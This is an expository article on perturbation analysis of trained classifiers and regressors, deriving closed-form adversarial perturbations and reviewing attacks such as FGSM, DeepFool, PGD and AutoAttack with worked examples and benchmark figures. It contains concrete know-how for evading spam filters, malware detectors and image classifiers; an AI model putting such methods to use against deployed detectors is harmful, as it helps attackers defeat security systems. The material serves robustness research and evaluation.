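# Perturbation analysis of linear, kernel and other classical learners, and its use in designing attacks

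## What perturbation analysis asks of a trained model

Perturbation analysis, also called sensitivity analysis, calculates how much a system's output changes when its input changes slightly. In machine learning, the system is a trained model, a function f whose parameters a learning algorithm has fitted to data. Its input is a vector x of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the word counts of an email. The analyst adds a small vector η, the input perturbation, and works out how large the change f(x + η) − f(x) can get and which direction of η makes it largest. An engineer who feeds the model noisy measurements needs to know the size of the change. An attacker who wants the model to make errors also needs to know the direction, because a perturbation in that direction changes the output most for its length.

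### Models, margins and gradients

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·x + b.

Each entry of w is the amount by which the output rises when the matching input rises by one. A kernel model compares the input with the training points instead:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here K is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, xᵢ is the i-th training point, and αᵢ is its learned weight. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, has linear and kernel versions.

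Classifiers bring a complication, since their output is a label, and a label either stays the same or jumps. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, therefore work one step earlier, with the score functions f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each class, of which the classifier picks the largest. If k is the class that the model predicts for the unperturbed x, the margin function

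L(x + η) = f_k(x + η) − max_{l≠k} f_l(x + η)

is the lead of that class over its closest rival. The label changes when L falls below zero. With only two classes a single score is enough: its sign gives the label, and its distance from zero plays the part of the margin.

The gradient ∇f(x) collects the derivatives of f with respect to every entry of x. It supplies the first-order approximation

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + η·∇f(x).

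For a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of the size of η, so halving the perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter. For a linear model, the gradient is w at every point and the error is zero. A kernel model's gradient varies from point to point and can be misleading. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, whose output flattens out far from the data. For a point on the outer edge of a class, the score of that class drops as the point moves into empty space, even though the other class lies in the opposite direction.

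How "slightly" an input has changed also has to be measured, and the measurement depends on the choice of norm. The 1-norm ‖η‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm ‖η‖₂ is the ordinary length, √(Σⱼ ηⱼ²), and the infinity-norm ‖η‖∞ is the largest absolute value. The budget ε is the largest size that the analyst allows, so ‖η‖ ≤ ε. Consider a linear model with two inputs, w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. Under the infinity-norm both inputs can move by 0.1, so the output can change by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Under the 2-norm the best perturbation points along w and changes the output by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Under the 1-norm the best perturbation changes only the second input, and the output changes by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. In general, the largest change in the output is ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·η when η has size one.

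The choice of norm affects how a perturbed image looks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe how a limit on the 2-norm or the infinity-norm leads to faint changes in all pixels, which look like blur, while a limit on the 1-norm leads to strong changes in a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise. Balda and colleagues begin with the requirement that an ideal observer, for images the human eye, would still give x + η its old label. Nobody has a formula for that observer, so they use a norm limit instead. In other applications the constraint has little to do with appearance. Someone disguising malware has to keep it working, and may be able to add instructions to the file but not remove any.

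### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Random noise and a chosen perturbation of the same length can have very different effects. In a linear model with weight vector w, a perturbation η of length r changes the output by r‖w‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between η and w. An attacker can align η with w to change the output by the full r‖w‖₂. If the direction is random, the mean square of cos θ is 1/d, where d is the number of input features, so the typical change is only r‖w‖₂/√d. With 10,000 features, random noise has to be about 100 times as long as an aligned perturbation to change the output by the same amount.

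Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) turned this into a theorem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They measure worst-case robustness by the length of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, averaged over inputs. They measure robustness to noise by the largest radius at which random perturbations flip the label with at most a set probability, also averaged over inputs. If that probability is 1%, their bounds for a linear classifier with 2,500 input features put the noise radius at 15 to 34 times the worst-case distance. Their example uses artificial images with one vertical or one horizontal line, on a background very slightly brighter for the vertical class. A linear classifier can separate the two classes without error by adding up the pixels, but a uniform change in brightness of length 0.1 flips its label, however large the image.

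Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard found the same gap on real data. They trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length one, and it misclassified 7% of the test images. The perturbation needed to flip its label had an average length of 0.08, compared with a noise radius of 0.97. This factor of 12 is within the range of roughly 9 to 19 that the theorem gives for images of 784 pixels. The average distance from a digit to the nearest example of the other digit was 0.72. Noise longer than that almost always left the label unchanged, even though a perturbation chosen to flip the label needed on average only one ninth of that distance.

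SVMs with polynomial kernels were more robust to both adversarial perturbations and random noise, but the gap between the two remained (0.19 against 2.15 for degree two, and 0.24 against 2.51 for degree three). The search for the smallest adversarial perturbation may miss shorter ones in these nonlinear models, so the true gap could be wider. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the theory to nonlinear classifiers and to a mixed case in which the attacker can choose any perturbation within a random subspace. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtains the √d factor for other kinds of noise as well, provided the linear classifier's weight vector is random. A test with random noise can therefore make a high-dimensional model look far more robust to adversarial perturbations than it is.

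### Evasion and poisoning

Perturbation analysis keeps the trained model fixed and changes only its input. An attack that does this at test time is called an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the normal learning procedure produces a faulty model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that access to 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. NIST, the US standards institute, counts evasion and poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks in its taxonomy, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues updated in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

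Evasion requires the derivative of the model's output with respect to the input x, while poisoning requires the derivative with respect to a training point. A training point affects the output only through the learned parameters.

Even for evasion alone, the right calculation depends on its purpose. The smallest perturbation that changes the label measures the model's sensitivity. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker who can perturb the input further has no reason to stop just past the boundary and will raise the wrong class's score as far as the budget permits. To judge security, they recommend plotting accuracy against the attack budget, because a model that is more accurate without an attack may lose accuracy sooner as the budget grows.

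### From error analysis to attacks

The calculation is older than its use on learned models. Numerical analysts use the condition number, which measures how much the solution of a problem changes when its data change slightly. *A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (2016) derives one for splitting a many-way array of numbers into simple parts. In signal processing, perturbation analysis gives a system's output error for a known input error, and Balda and colleagues take the term from that field. Statisticians have long studied the related question of how far an estimate moves when one observation changes, which is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

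Machine-learning researchers began studying small input changes to understand classifiers. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001), Golland looked for the change that would make an example resemble the other class without altering it in any other way. Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation of a single decision as the gradient of the class probability, and proposed using this definition for any classification method.

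They tested the method on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point by a vote among the closest training points. Such a classifier has no useful gradient, so they fitted a smooth imitation to its labels, with an error of 3%, and differentiated the imitation. The result made botanical sense on measurements of iris flowers, where one species differed from *Iris versicolor* by its smaller petals and another by its larger ones. But an explanation obtained this way is reliable only to the extent that the imitation matches the classifier.

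Work on attacks developed separately, around spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied a naive Bayes filter, which adds up one contribution from each feature of a message and compares the total with a threshold. Each change to the message carries a penalty for the spammer and lowers the total by a known amount. The spammer wants the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the message below the threshold. Because features take discrete values, this is an integer program. It is hard to solve in general, so they solved it approximately by dynamic programming. This is the familiar problem of finding the smallest change that makes the margin negative, though it involves no gradient.

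A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. It measured the changes made in an attack by a 1-norm with a separate coefficient for each feature. Spammers could evade a filter with few edits if they started with the words that had the largest absolute weights, and defenders responded with filters whose weights were more even.

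Earlier attacks had covered linear classifiers and a class of nonlinear ones with simple, convex regions. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade PDF malware detectors, including kernel SVMs and neural networks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) traces the method back to Golland's, which was a tool for interpreting classifiers. The better-known discovery in deep networks also began with interpretation. According to Biggio and Roli, Christian Szegedy and colleagues wanted to visualise what image classifiers had learned. They expected that an image would have to change visibly before its label did, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

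### The claim of generality

By 2018 there were many attacks on neural networks, each derived separately. In *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) argued that the best-known ones all implicitly use a first-order approximation of either the classifier's scores or its training loss. With this approximation, designing an attack becomes a convex optimisation problem. Their first theorem gives the Jacobian of a neural network, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, as a product of one factor per layer. They add that the result applies to general classifiers and to regression. The title of the longer version, from December 2018, broadens the claim to "learning algorithms".

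The experiments in that longer version are narrower, because all seven models tested are neural networks. Balda and colleagues attacked four classifiers, two trained on handwritten digits and two on small colour photographs. They also attacked three regression models, two of them autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and the third a network that adds colour to grey pictures. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Balda Cañizares, 2019) includes some theory for linear classifiers, but largely to explain the behaviour of deep networks.

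The claim that the framework extends beyond neural networks still needs testing on other learners, and there are reasons to expect uneven results. The score must be differentiable, and its derivative must predict the score's change reasonably well over the whole distance ε. A linear model satisfies both conditions exactly. A model with a Gaussian kernel has a derivative everywhere, but that derivative is close to zero far from the training points. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and the first-order approximation wrongly predicts that no small perturbation has any effect. For such models, Biggio and Roli point to more complex search strategies, or to attacking a differentiable surrogate trained in place of the tree, in the hope that the same perturbation also fools the original.

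## Turning a first-order approximation into an attack

An adversarial example has to change the model's label but not the label that a human observer would give. Balda and colleagues treat the observer as a second classifier, with score functions g₁, g₂ and so on, and look for a perturbation η with

L_f(x + η) < 0 and L_g(x + η) > 0.

L_f is the model's margin function, and L_g is the observer's, built in the same way from the g's. The problem would be hard even if the observer's scores were known, because the model's margin can rise and fall many times as η varies, and a search may miss the values of η where it is negative.

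Balda and colleagues therefore swap each condition for a simpler one. They replace the model's margin, written L from here on, with its first-order approximation at x, and the observer with a limit on the norm:

L(x) + η·∇L(x) < 0 and ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

Both conditions are convex, meaning that if two perturbations satisfy them, so does every perturbation on the straight line between the two. Standard software solves such problems quickly. However, the norm limit is only a rough measure of what a person would notice. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms, but hardly anyone would notice it.

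### When the linearised problem has no solution

Let v be the gradient ∇L(x) and q the exponent of the dual norm, so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality gives |η·v| ≤ ‖η‖_p ‖v‖_q, so a perturbation within the budget ε cannot lower the approximated margin below L(x) − ε‖v‖_q. If ε‖v‖_q is smaller than L(x), the linearised problem has no solution. A solution therefore requires a budget of at least L(x)/‖v‖_q. For a margin of 1 and a gradient of (3, −4), this minimum is 1/7 in the infinity-norm, 1/5 in the 2-norm and 1/4 in the 1-norm.

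Balda and colleagues conclude that an adversarial perturbation must have at least this norm. That holds for the approximation but isn't guaranteed for a nonlinear model, because the approximation drops every term that describes how the margin curves. Suppose the margin along some direction is 1 − t − 10t², where t is the distance moved. The initial slope is −1, so the linearised problem has no solution for any budget below 1, but the real margin reaches zero at t ≈ 0.27. The approximation can also wrongly predict that an attack will succeed. A margin of 1 − t + t² has the same initial slope but never falls below 0.75.

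The estimated distance to the decision boundary also depends on which scores the analyst uses. In their earlier paper, Balda and colleagues define the scores as class probabilities. For a two-class linear model whose raw scores differ by 5, the true distance is 5/‖w‖_q, where w is the difference between the two weight vectors. Computed from probabilities, the margin is 0.987 and its gradient is 0.013 times w, so the estimated distance is about 74/‖w‖_q, which is almost 15 times too long.

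A real guarantee needs the steepest slope anywhere in the region, since the margin might fall faster further out. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, whom Balda and colleagues credit with the same linearised problem, proved such a result for classifiers with continuously differentiable scores. Choose any radius R. The label k cannot change for any perturbation whose p-norm is at most the smaller of R and

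min_{l≠k} (f_k(x) − f_l(x)) / max_{‖y−x‖_p ≤ R} ‖∇f_k(y) − ∇f_l(y)‖_q.

The proof writes the change in each score difference as an integral of its gradient along the path from x to x + η, then applies Hölder's inequality at every point of the path. The analyst can choose the R that gives the largest guarantee. For the margin 1 − t − 10t², the steepest slope within distance R is 1 + 20R, and the best choice, R = 0.2, certifies a distance of 0.2. The true distance is 0.27, while the gradient at the starting point alone gives an estimate of 1. The bound is exact for linear classifiers. For other models, the denominator is the difficult part because it requires bounding the gradient over a whole ball.

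### Two programs and their solutions

Since the linearised problem may have no solution, Balda and colleagues keep one of its conditions and turn the other into the quantity to minimise. The fixed-budget program lowers the margin as far as the budget allows:

minimise L(x) + η·v subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

Its solution is

η = −ε sign(v) ⊙ |v|^(q−1) / ‖v‖_q^(q−1),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the sign, absolute value and power also apply to each entry separately. Two checks confirm it. Because (q−1)p = q, the vector |v|^(q−1) has p-norm ‖v‖_q^(q−1), so η has size exactly ε. The product η·v equals −ε‖v‖_q, which is the lowest value that Hölder's inequality permits. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, had already derived the same expression for the training loss, as a step towards a training method.

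The minimum-norm program insists on the label change instead:

minimise ‖η‖_p subject to L(x) + η·v ≤ 0.

The constraint requires −η·v to be at least L(x). By Hölder's inequality −η·v is at most ‖η‖_p ‖v‖_q, so the norm of η must be at least L(x)/‖v‖_q. The fixed-budget solution attains this bound when ε is set to L(x)/‖v‖_q, and substituting that value gives

η = −L(x) sign(v) ⊙ |v|^(q−1) / ‖v‖_q^q.

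The norm in the denominator is raised to the power q. Balda and colleagues print q − 1, which cannot be right. For p = 2, their version reads η = −L(x)v/‖v‖₂, and the approximated margin becomes L(x)(1 − ‖v‖₂), which is zero only if the gradient has length one. With L(x) = 1 and v = (3, −4), the printed formula gives a perturbation of length 1, where 0.2 is enough. If the gradient is shorter than one, the perturbation stops before the boundary. The error does not affect their attacks, which use the fixed-budget program.

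The closed forms for the three common norms are below, each worked out for the example L(x) = 1, v = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1.

| Norm limiting η | Fixed budget | Example | Minimum norm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | −εv/‖v‖₂ | (−0.06, 0.08), margin 0.5 | −L(x)v/‖v‖₂² | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| infinity-norm | −ε sign(v) | (−0.1, 0.1), margin 0.3 | −L(x) sign(v)/‖v‖₁ | (−0.143, 0.143) |
| 1-norm | −ε sign(v_j) in the steepest entry j, 0 elsewhere | (0, 0.1), margin 0.6 | −L(x)/v_j in entry j, 0 elsewhere | (0, 0.25) |

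Under a 1-norm constraint, the optimal perturbation need not be unique. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out that if several gradient entries tie for the largest absolute value, the attacker can divide the budget among them in any proportion.

For any given norm, both programs produce perturbations in the same direction that differ only in size. A fixed budget keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label unchanged, as it does in all three rows of the example. The minimum-norm solution crosses the approximated boundary however far away it is, so the perturbation may be visible. Attackers can add other convex constraints, such as the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. Hein and Andriushchenko give an algorithm that respects such limits in time proportional to d log d for d input features.

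With many classes, the attacker also has to choose which boundary to approach. The class with the closest score, which the margin function uses, may not have the nearest boundary. If one class trails by 1 with a gradient difference of size 1, its boundary is a distance of 1 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of size 4 has a boundary only 0.5 away. For a linear model, dividing each class's score gap by the dual norm of its gradient difference ranks the boundaries correctly by distance.

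### Known attacks as special cases

The best-known attack of this family is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It approximates the training loss J instead of the margin and raises it as far as an infinity-norm budget allows:

η = ε sign(∇J(x)).

This is the fixed-budget solution with L replaced by −J, and it takes a single gradient computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1 produced error rates of 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong labels was 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. Designers favour nearly linear components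 because they are easier to train, but a linear output can change a great deal when thousands of inputs each change slightly.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) solves the minimum-norm program repeatedly. At each step, it linearises the scores at the current point, uses the ratio of lead to gradient difference to find the nearest boundary, and moves to that boundary. It stops once the label has changed. Since the procedure tends to end on the boundary itself, the final perturbation is lengthened by 2%. The paper's formula for a general norm has the correct power q in the denominator.

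For two classes, DeepFool amounts to Newton's method for finding a zero of the score. It does not guarantee the shortest perturbation. For example, if a perturbation of size t gives a margin of 1 − t − 10t², the first step goes to t = 1. The label has already changed there, so DeepFool stops, although a perturbation of about 0.27 would have been enough.

In their tests it still found far shorter perturbations than FGSM. For the GoogLeNet network, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image, compared with 4.7% for FGSM with a budget large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. Part of this gap arises because the comparison measures length by the 2-norm, while FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, which is optimal only for the infinity-norm.

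The basic iterative method, which Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio proposed in 2016, splits FGSM into several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also begins at a random point within the budget. Its update is

η_{t+1} = Π(η_t + α sign(∇J(x + η_t))),

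where α is the step size and Π moves the perturbation back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step leaves it. For the infinity-norm, Π simply cuts off every entry at −ε and ε.

| Attack | Function approximated | Condition kept | Steps | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | training loss | infinity-norm budget | one | no |
| Basic iterative method | training loss | infinity-norm budget | several | no |
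| PGD | training loss | norm budget | several | yes |
| DeepFool | lead over the class with the nearest approximated boundary | label change | until the label changes | no |
| Balda and colleagues, iterative | margin function | norm budget | several | optional |

The scheme also covers targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label, if the attacker replaces the closest rival class in the margin function with the target class. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) later extended this kind of decomposition by treating the loss, the optimiser and the random start as interchangeable parts.

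The method of Balda and colleagues matches PGD less closely than it appears to in the table. They take T steps of size ε/T, so the perturbation can reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, so some steps can reverse direction and the perturbation can still reach the edge. Balda and colleagues also use the random vector only to shift the point at which they compute the first gradient, whereas the original PGD starts the whole search from the random point.

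### What iteration and random starts add

Each extra step replaces an outdated gradient with a current one, which helps more when the gradient changes quickly within the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained one MNIST network in the ordinary way, and a single FGSM step cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, leaving little for further steps to reduce. They trained another network on perturbed images to make it resistant. It scored 98.8% without an attack and 95.6% under FGSM. PGD reduced its accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. Twenty random starts reduced it to 90.4% with 40 steps each and 89.3% with 100. Restarts helped more than extra steps here but took far more computation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a resistant network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so an evaluation with FGSM alone would have overstated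 its robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

Random starts matter because the loss has many peaks within the budget, and an uphill search that always begins at x may keep reaching the same one. Some of the successful perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found had a negative inner product with the gradient at x. The first-order approximation at x predicts that such a perturbation lowers the loss, so a single gradient step from x could not have produced it. A random start is also necessary where the gradient at x is zero, as in some attacks on regression models.

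Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images and found local maxima of the loss that were far apart but had very similar values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but later tests cast doubt on this.

The evidence is mixed on how linear networks are over the distance that an attack covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks and found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different linear pieces. The line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction, which counts against the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave. But a function can stay close to linear across many pieces if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, report that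 a linear approximation predicted the outputs of networks well, even along adversarial directions. They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks with data confined to a low-dimensional subspace and perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. The gradient at x therefore seems to be a good guide to the direction an attack should take, but a poorer guide to exactly where the label changes.

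### The experiments of 2018

Balda and colleagues attacked two classifiers for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifiers were a small convolutional network called LeNet-5 and a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were the Network in Network and a 40-layer DenseNet. The researchers limited the perturbation in the infinity-norm and measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify.

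Lowering the margin in a single step fooled the networks more often than FGSM did. A variant that needs less computation, because it lowers only the predicted class's score and ignores the other classes, performed about as well as FGSM. With several steps, the margin attack beat both DeepFool and PGD, though iterative attacks were not always much better than single-step ones. These results make a reasonable case for attacking the margin rather than the training loss, since the margin decides the label. They are weaker evidence against PGD, because the comparison used a restricted version of it and included no networks trained to resist attacks. Balda and colleagues thought PGD might still be the better choice for adversarial training.

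They also proposed the ratio L(x)/‖∇L(x)‖_q, averaged over the test images, as a measure of robustness. Computing it requires only the scores and their gradients at x, whereas the DeepFool paper's measure requires running an attack on every image. They computed it for the infinity-norm, so q = 1.

| Network | Test error | Average ratio L/‖∇L‖₁ | DeepFool measure | Budget at which DeepFool fools over 99% |
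|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.9% | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 13.8% | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the DenseNet's ratio of 0.002 is about half a brightness level in an ordinary image file. The DenseNet was easier to fool than the Network in Network, although it made fewer than half as many errors on unperturbed photographs.

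The two measures agree less well on size than on ranking. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio is only a third of the DeepFool measure, which divides the perturbation by the norm of the image. The comparison also covers only four networks, none of which had a defence. The ratio would mislead for a model with gradient masking, where the gradients are very small at the test images even though an error lies nearby.

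### AutoAttack, the standard test in 2025 and 2026

By 2020 many published defences had failed against attacks that their designers had not tried, or had not tuned well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of the failures to PGD. Its fixed step size can suit one model and not another, and the gradient of its usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, can vanish. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all raw scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any predicted label.

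Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective or if the best value has stopped improving. The attack can also replace cross-entropy with a new loss, the negative of the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores does not change this loss. In tests on 43 models, the new loss mattered more than the new step rule. With cross-entropy, the best version of ordinary PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.8%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the new one.

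AutoAttack, the resulting suite, runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the new objective, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Like DeepFool it looks for the smallest perturbation, but after crossing the boundary it pulls the point back towards the original and continues. Its random starts lie at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far.
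- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, to 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the new objective. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 90% accuracy under each of the three gradient attacks, but Square Attack lowered it to 88.6%, about one point below the previously reported figure, so PGD had missed some successful perturbations. Any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, since a stronger attack can only lower it. Croce and Hein therefore recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

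It still has this role. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. PGD is also still used, but its results depend heavily on how the tester configures it, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes.

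One improvement on AutoAttack comes from the linear analysis. AutoAttack selects its nine target classes by score alone. Melamed and colleagues take the 100 classes with the highest scores, rank them by lead divided by the norm of the gradient difference, as DeepFool does, and run Auto-PGD on the best nine. On robust models for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), their attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack succeeded on and several more. For one image, the successful target ranked 52nd by score. Their attack needs about 1,900 passes through the network per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, because it omits AutoAttack's other attacks.

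The quality of an attack's code also matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many robustness tests still rely on unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs gradient attacks under identical conditions and ranks each implementation separately, so testers can choose a strong attack and a reliable implementation of it.

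## Linear classifiers and regressors: exact sensitivities

A linear model f(x) = w·x + b is its own first-order approximation, so the closed-form perturbations that Balda and colleagues use as approximations for neural networks are exact for it. Under a p-norm budget ε, they change the output by the full ε‖w‖_q, where q is the exponent of the dual norm.

With two classes, the distance from x to the decision boundary is

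|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

An attacker with budget ε can always change a linear classifier's label for an input if ε exceeds the input's distance from the decision boundary, and never if ε is smaller. An analyst can therefore calculate robust accuracy without running an attack, by counting the correctly classified test inputs that lie more than ε from the boundary.

FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. No other perturbation within the same per-pixel limit can raise the loss more on any image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after FGSM changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

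### One example in three norms

For w = (2, −1, 2), b = −1 and x = (1, 0, 1), the score w·x + b is 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3, so a perturbation η reaches the boundary when w·η = −3.

| Norm limiting η | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest η | Perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | ‖w‖₂ = 3 | 3/3 = 1 | (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| infinity-norm | ‖w‖₁ = 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6, −0.6) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) |
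| 1-norm | ‖w‖∞ = 2 | 3/2 = 1.5 | (−1.5, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 1) |

Multiplying out w·η confirms all three rows, since −4/3 − 1/3 − 4/3, −1.2 − 0.6 − 1.2 and −3 + 0 + 0 each equal −3. The perturbed inputs lie exactly on the boundary, so an attacker has to go slightly further to cross it. Because the first and third weights are equal, (0, 0, −1.5) and (−0.75, 0, −0.75) are equally small in the 1-norm.

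Each vector is the smallest only in its own norm. The 2-norm solution changes two entries by 0.67, which exceeds an infinity-norm budget of 0.6, and the infinity-norm solution has a 2-norm of 1.04.

### The worst error in regression

A regression model has no boundary to cross, so the attacker simply tries to make the error as large as possible. If the error before the attack is e = y − w·x − b, the perturbation turns it into e − w·η. The attacker gives w·η the opposite sign to e and its full size, ε‖w‖_q. The worst squared error is therefore

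(|y − w·x − b| + ε‖w‖_q)².

Suppose the model in the example predicts 3 where the true value is 4. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.1, the attacker can lower the prediction to 2.5, which raises the squared error from 1 to 2.25. With the same budget, the squared error can reach 1.69 under the 2-norm and 1.44 under the 1-norm.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, average this expression over inputs to obtain the adversarial risk. Since (a + b)² lies between a² + b² and twice that sum, the adversarial risk is between one and two times

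MSE + ε²‖w‖_q²,

where MSE is the ordinary mean squared error. Robustness thus depends on how well the model predicts and how large its weights are, which is one reason to penalise large weights in training. For a nonlinear regressor, the same formula with the function's steepest slope in place of ‖w‖_q gives only an upper bound.

### The effect of dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the term ε‖w‖₁. If the d weights have an average absolute value m, an infinity-norm attack changes the score by εmd, so the total change grows with the number of inputs even though the budget for each input stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Changing every input by one brightness level out of 255 can change the score as much as switching about 590 inputs of average weight from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that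 a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of its inputs, but a linear one adds them all up. A linear classifier also cannot be constant around the training points and still give them different outputs, whereas a deep network could in principle do both.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels. If each entry of η is +ε or −ε with equal probability, the change in the score has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂. When all weights have absolute value m, this standard deviation is εm√d, so the attack has √d times the effect of typical noise. The ratio is also √d under the 2-norm, but here it depends on the weights. If only k weights are nonzero and they have equal absolute values, the ratio is √k regardless of d.

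Regression has a similar gap between random and worst-case perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for a linear model with Gaussian inputs, the extra error from random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows if we ignore a small fixed share of them. The extra error from the worst perturbation does not vanish.

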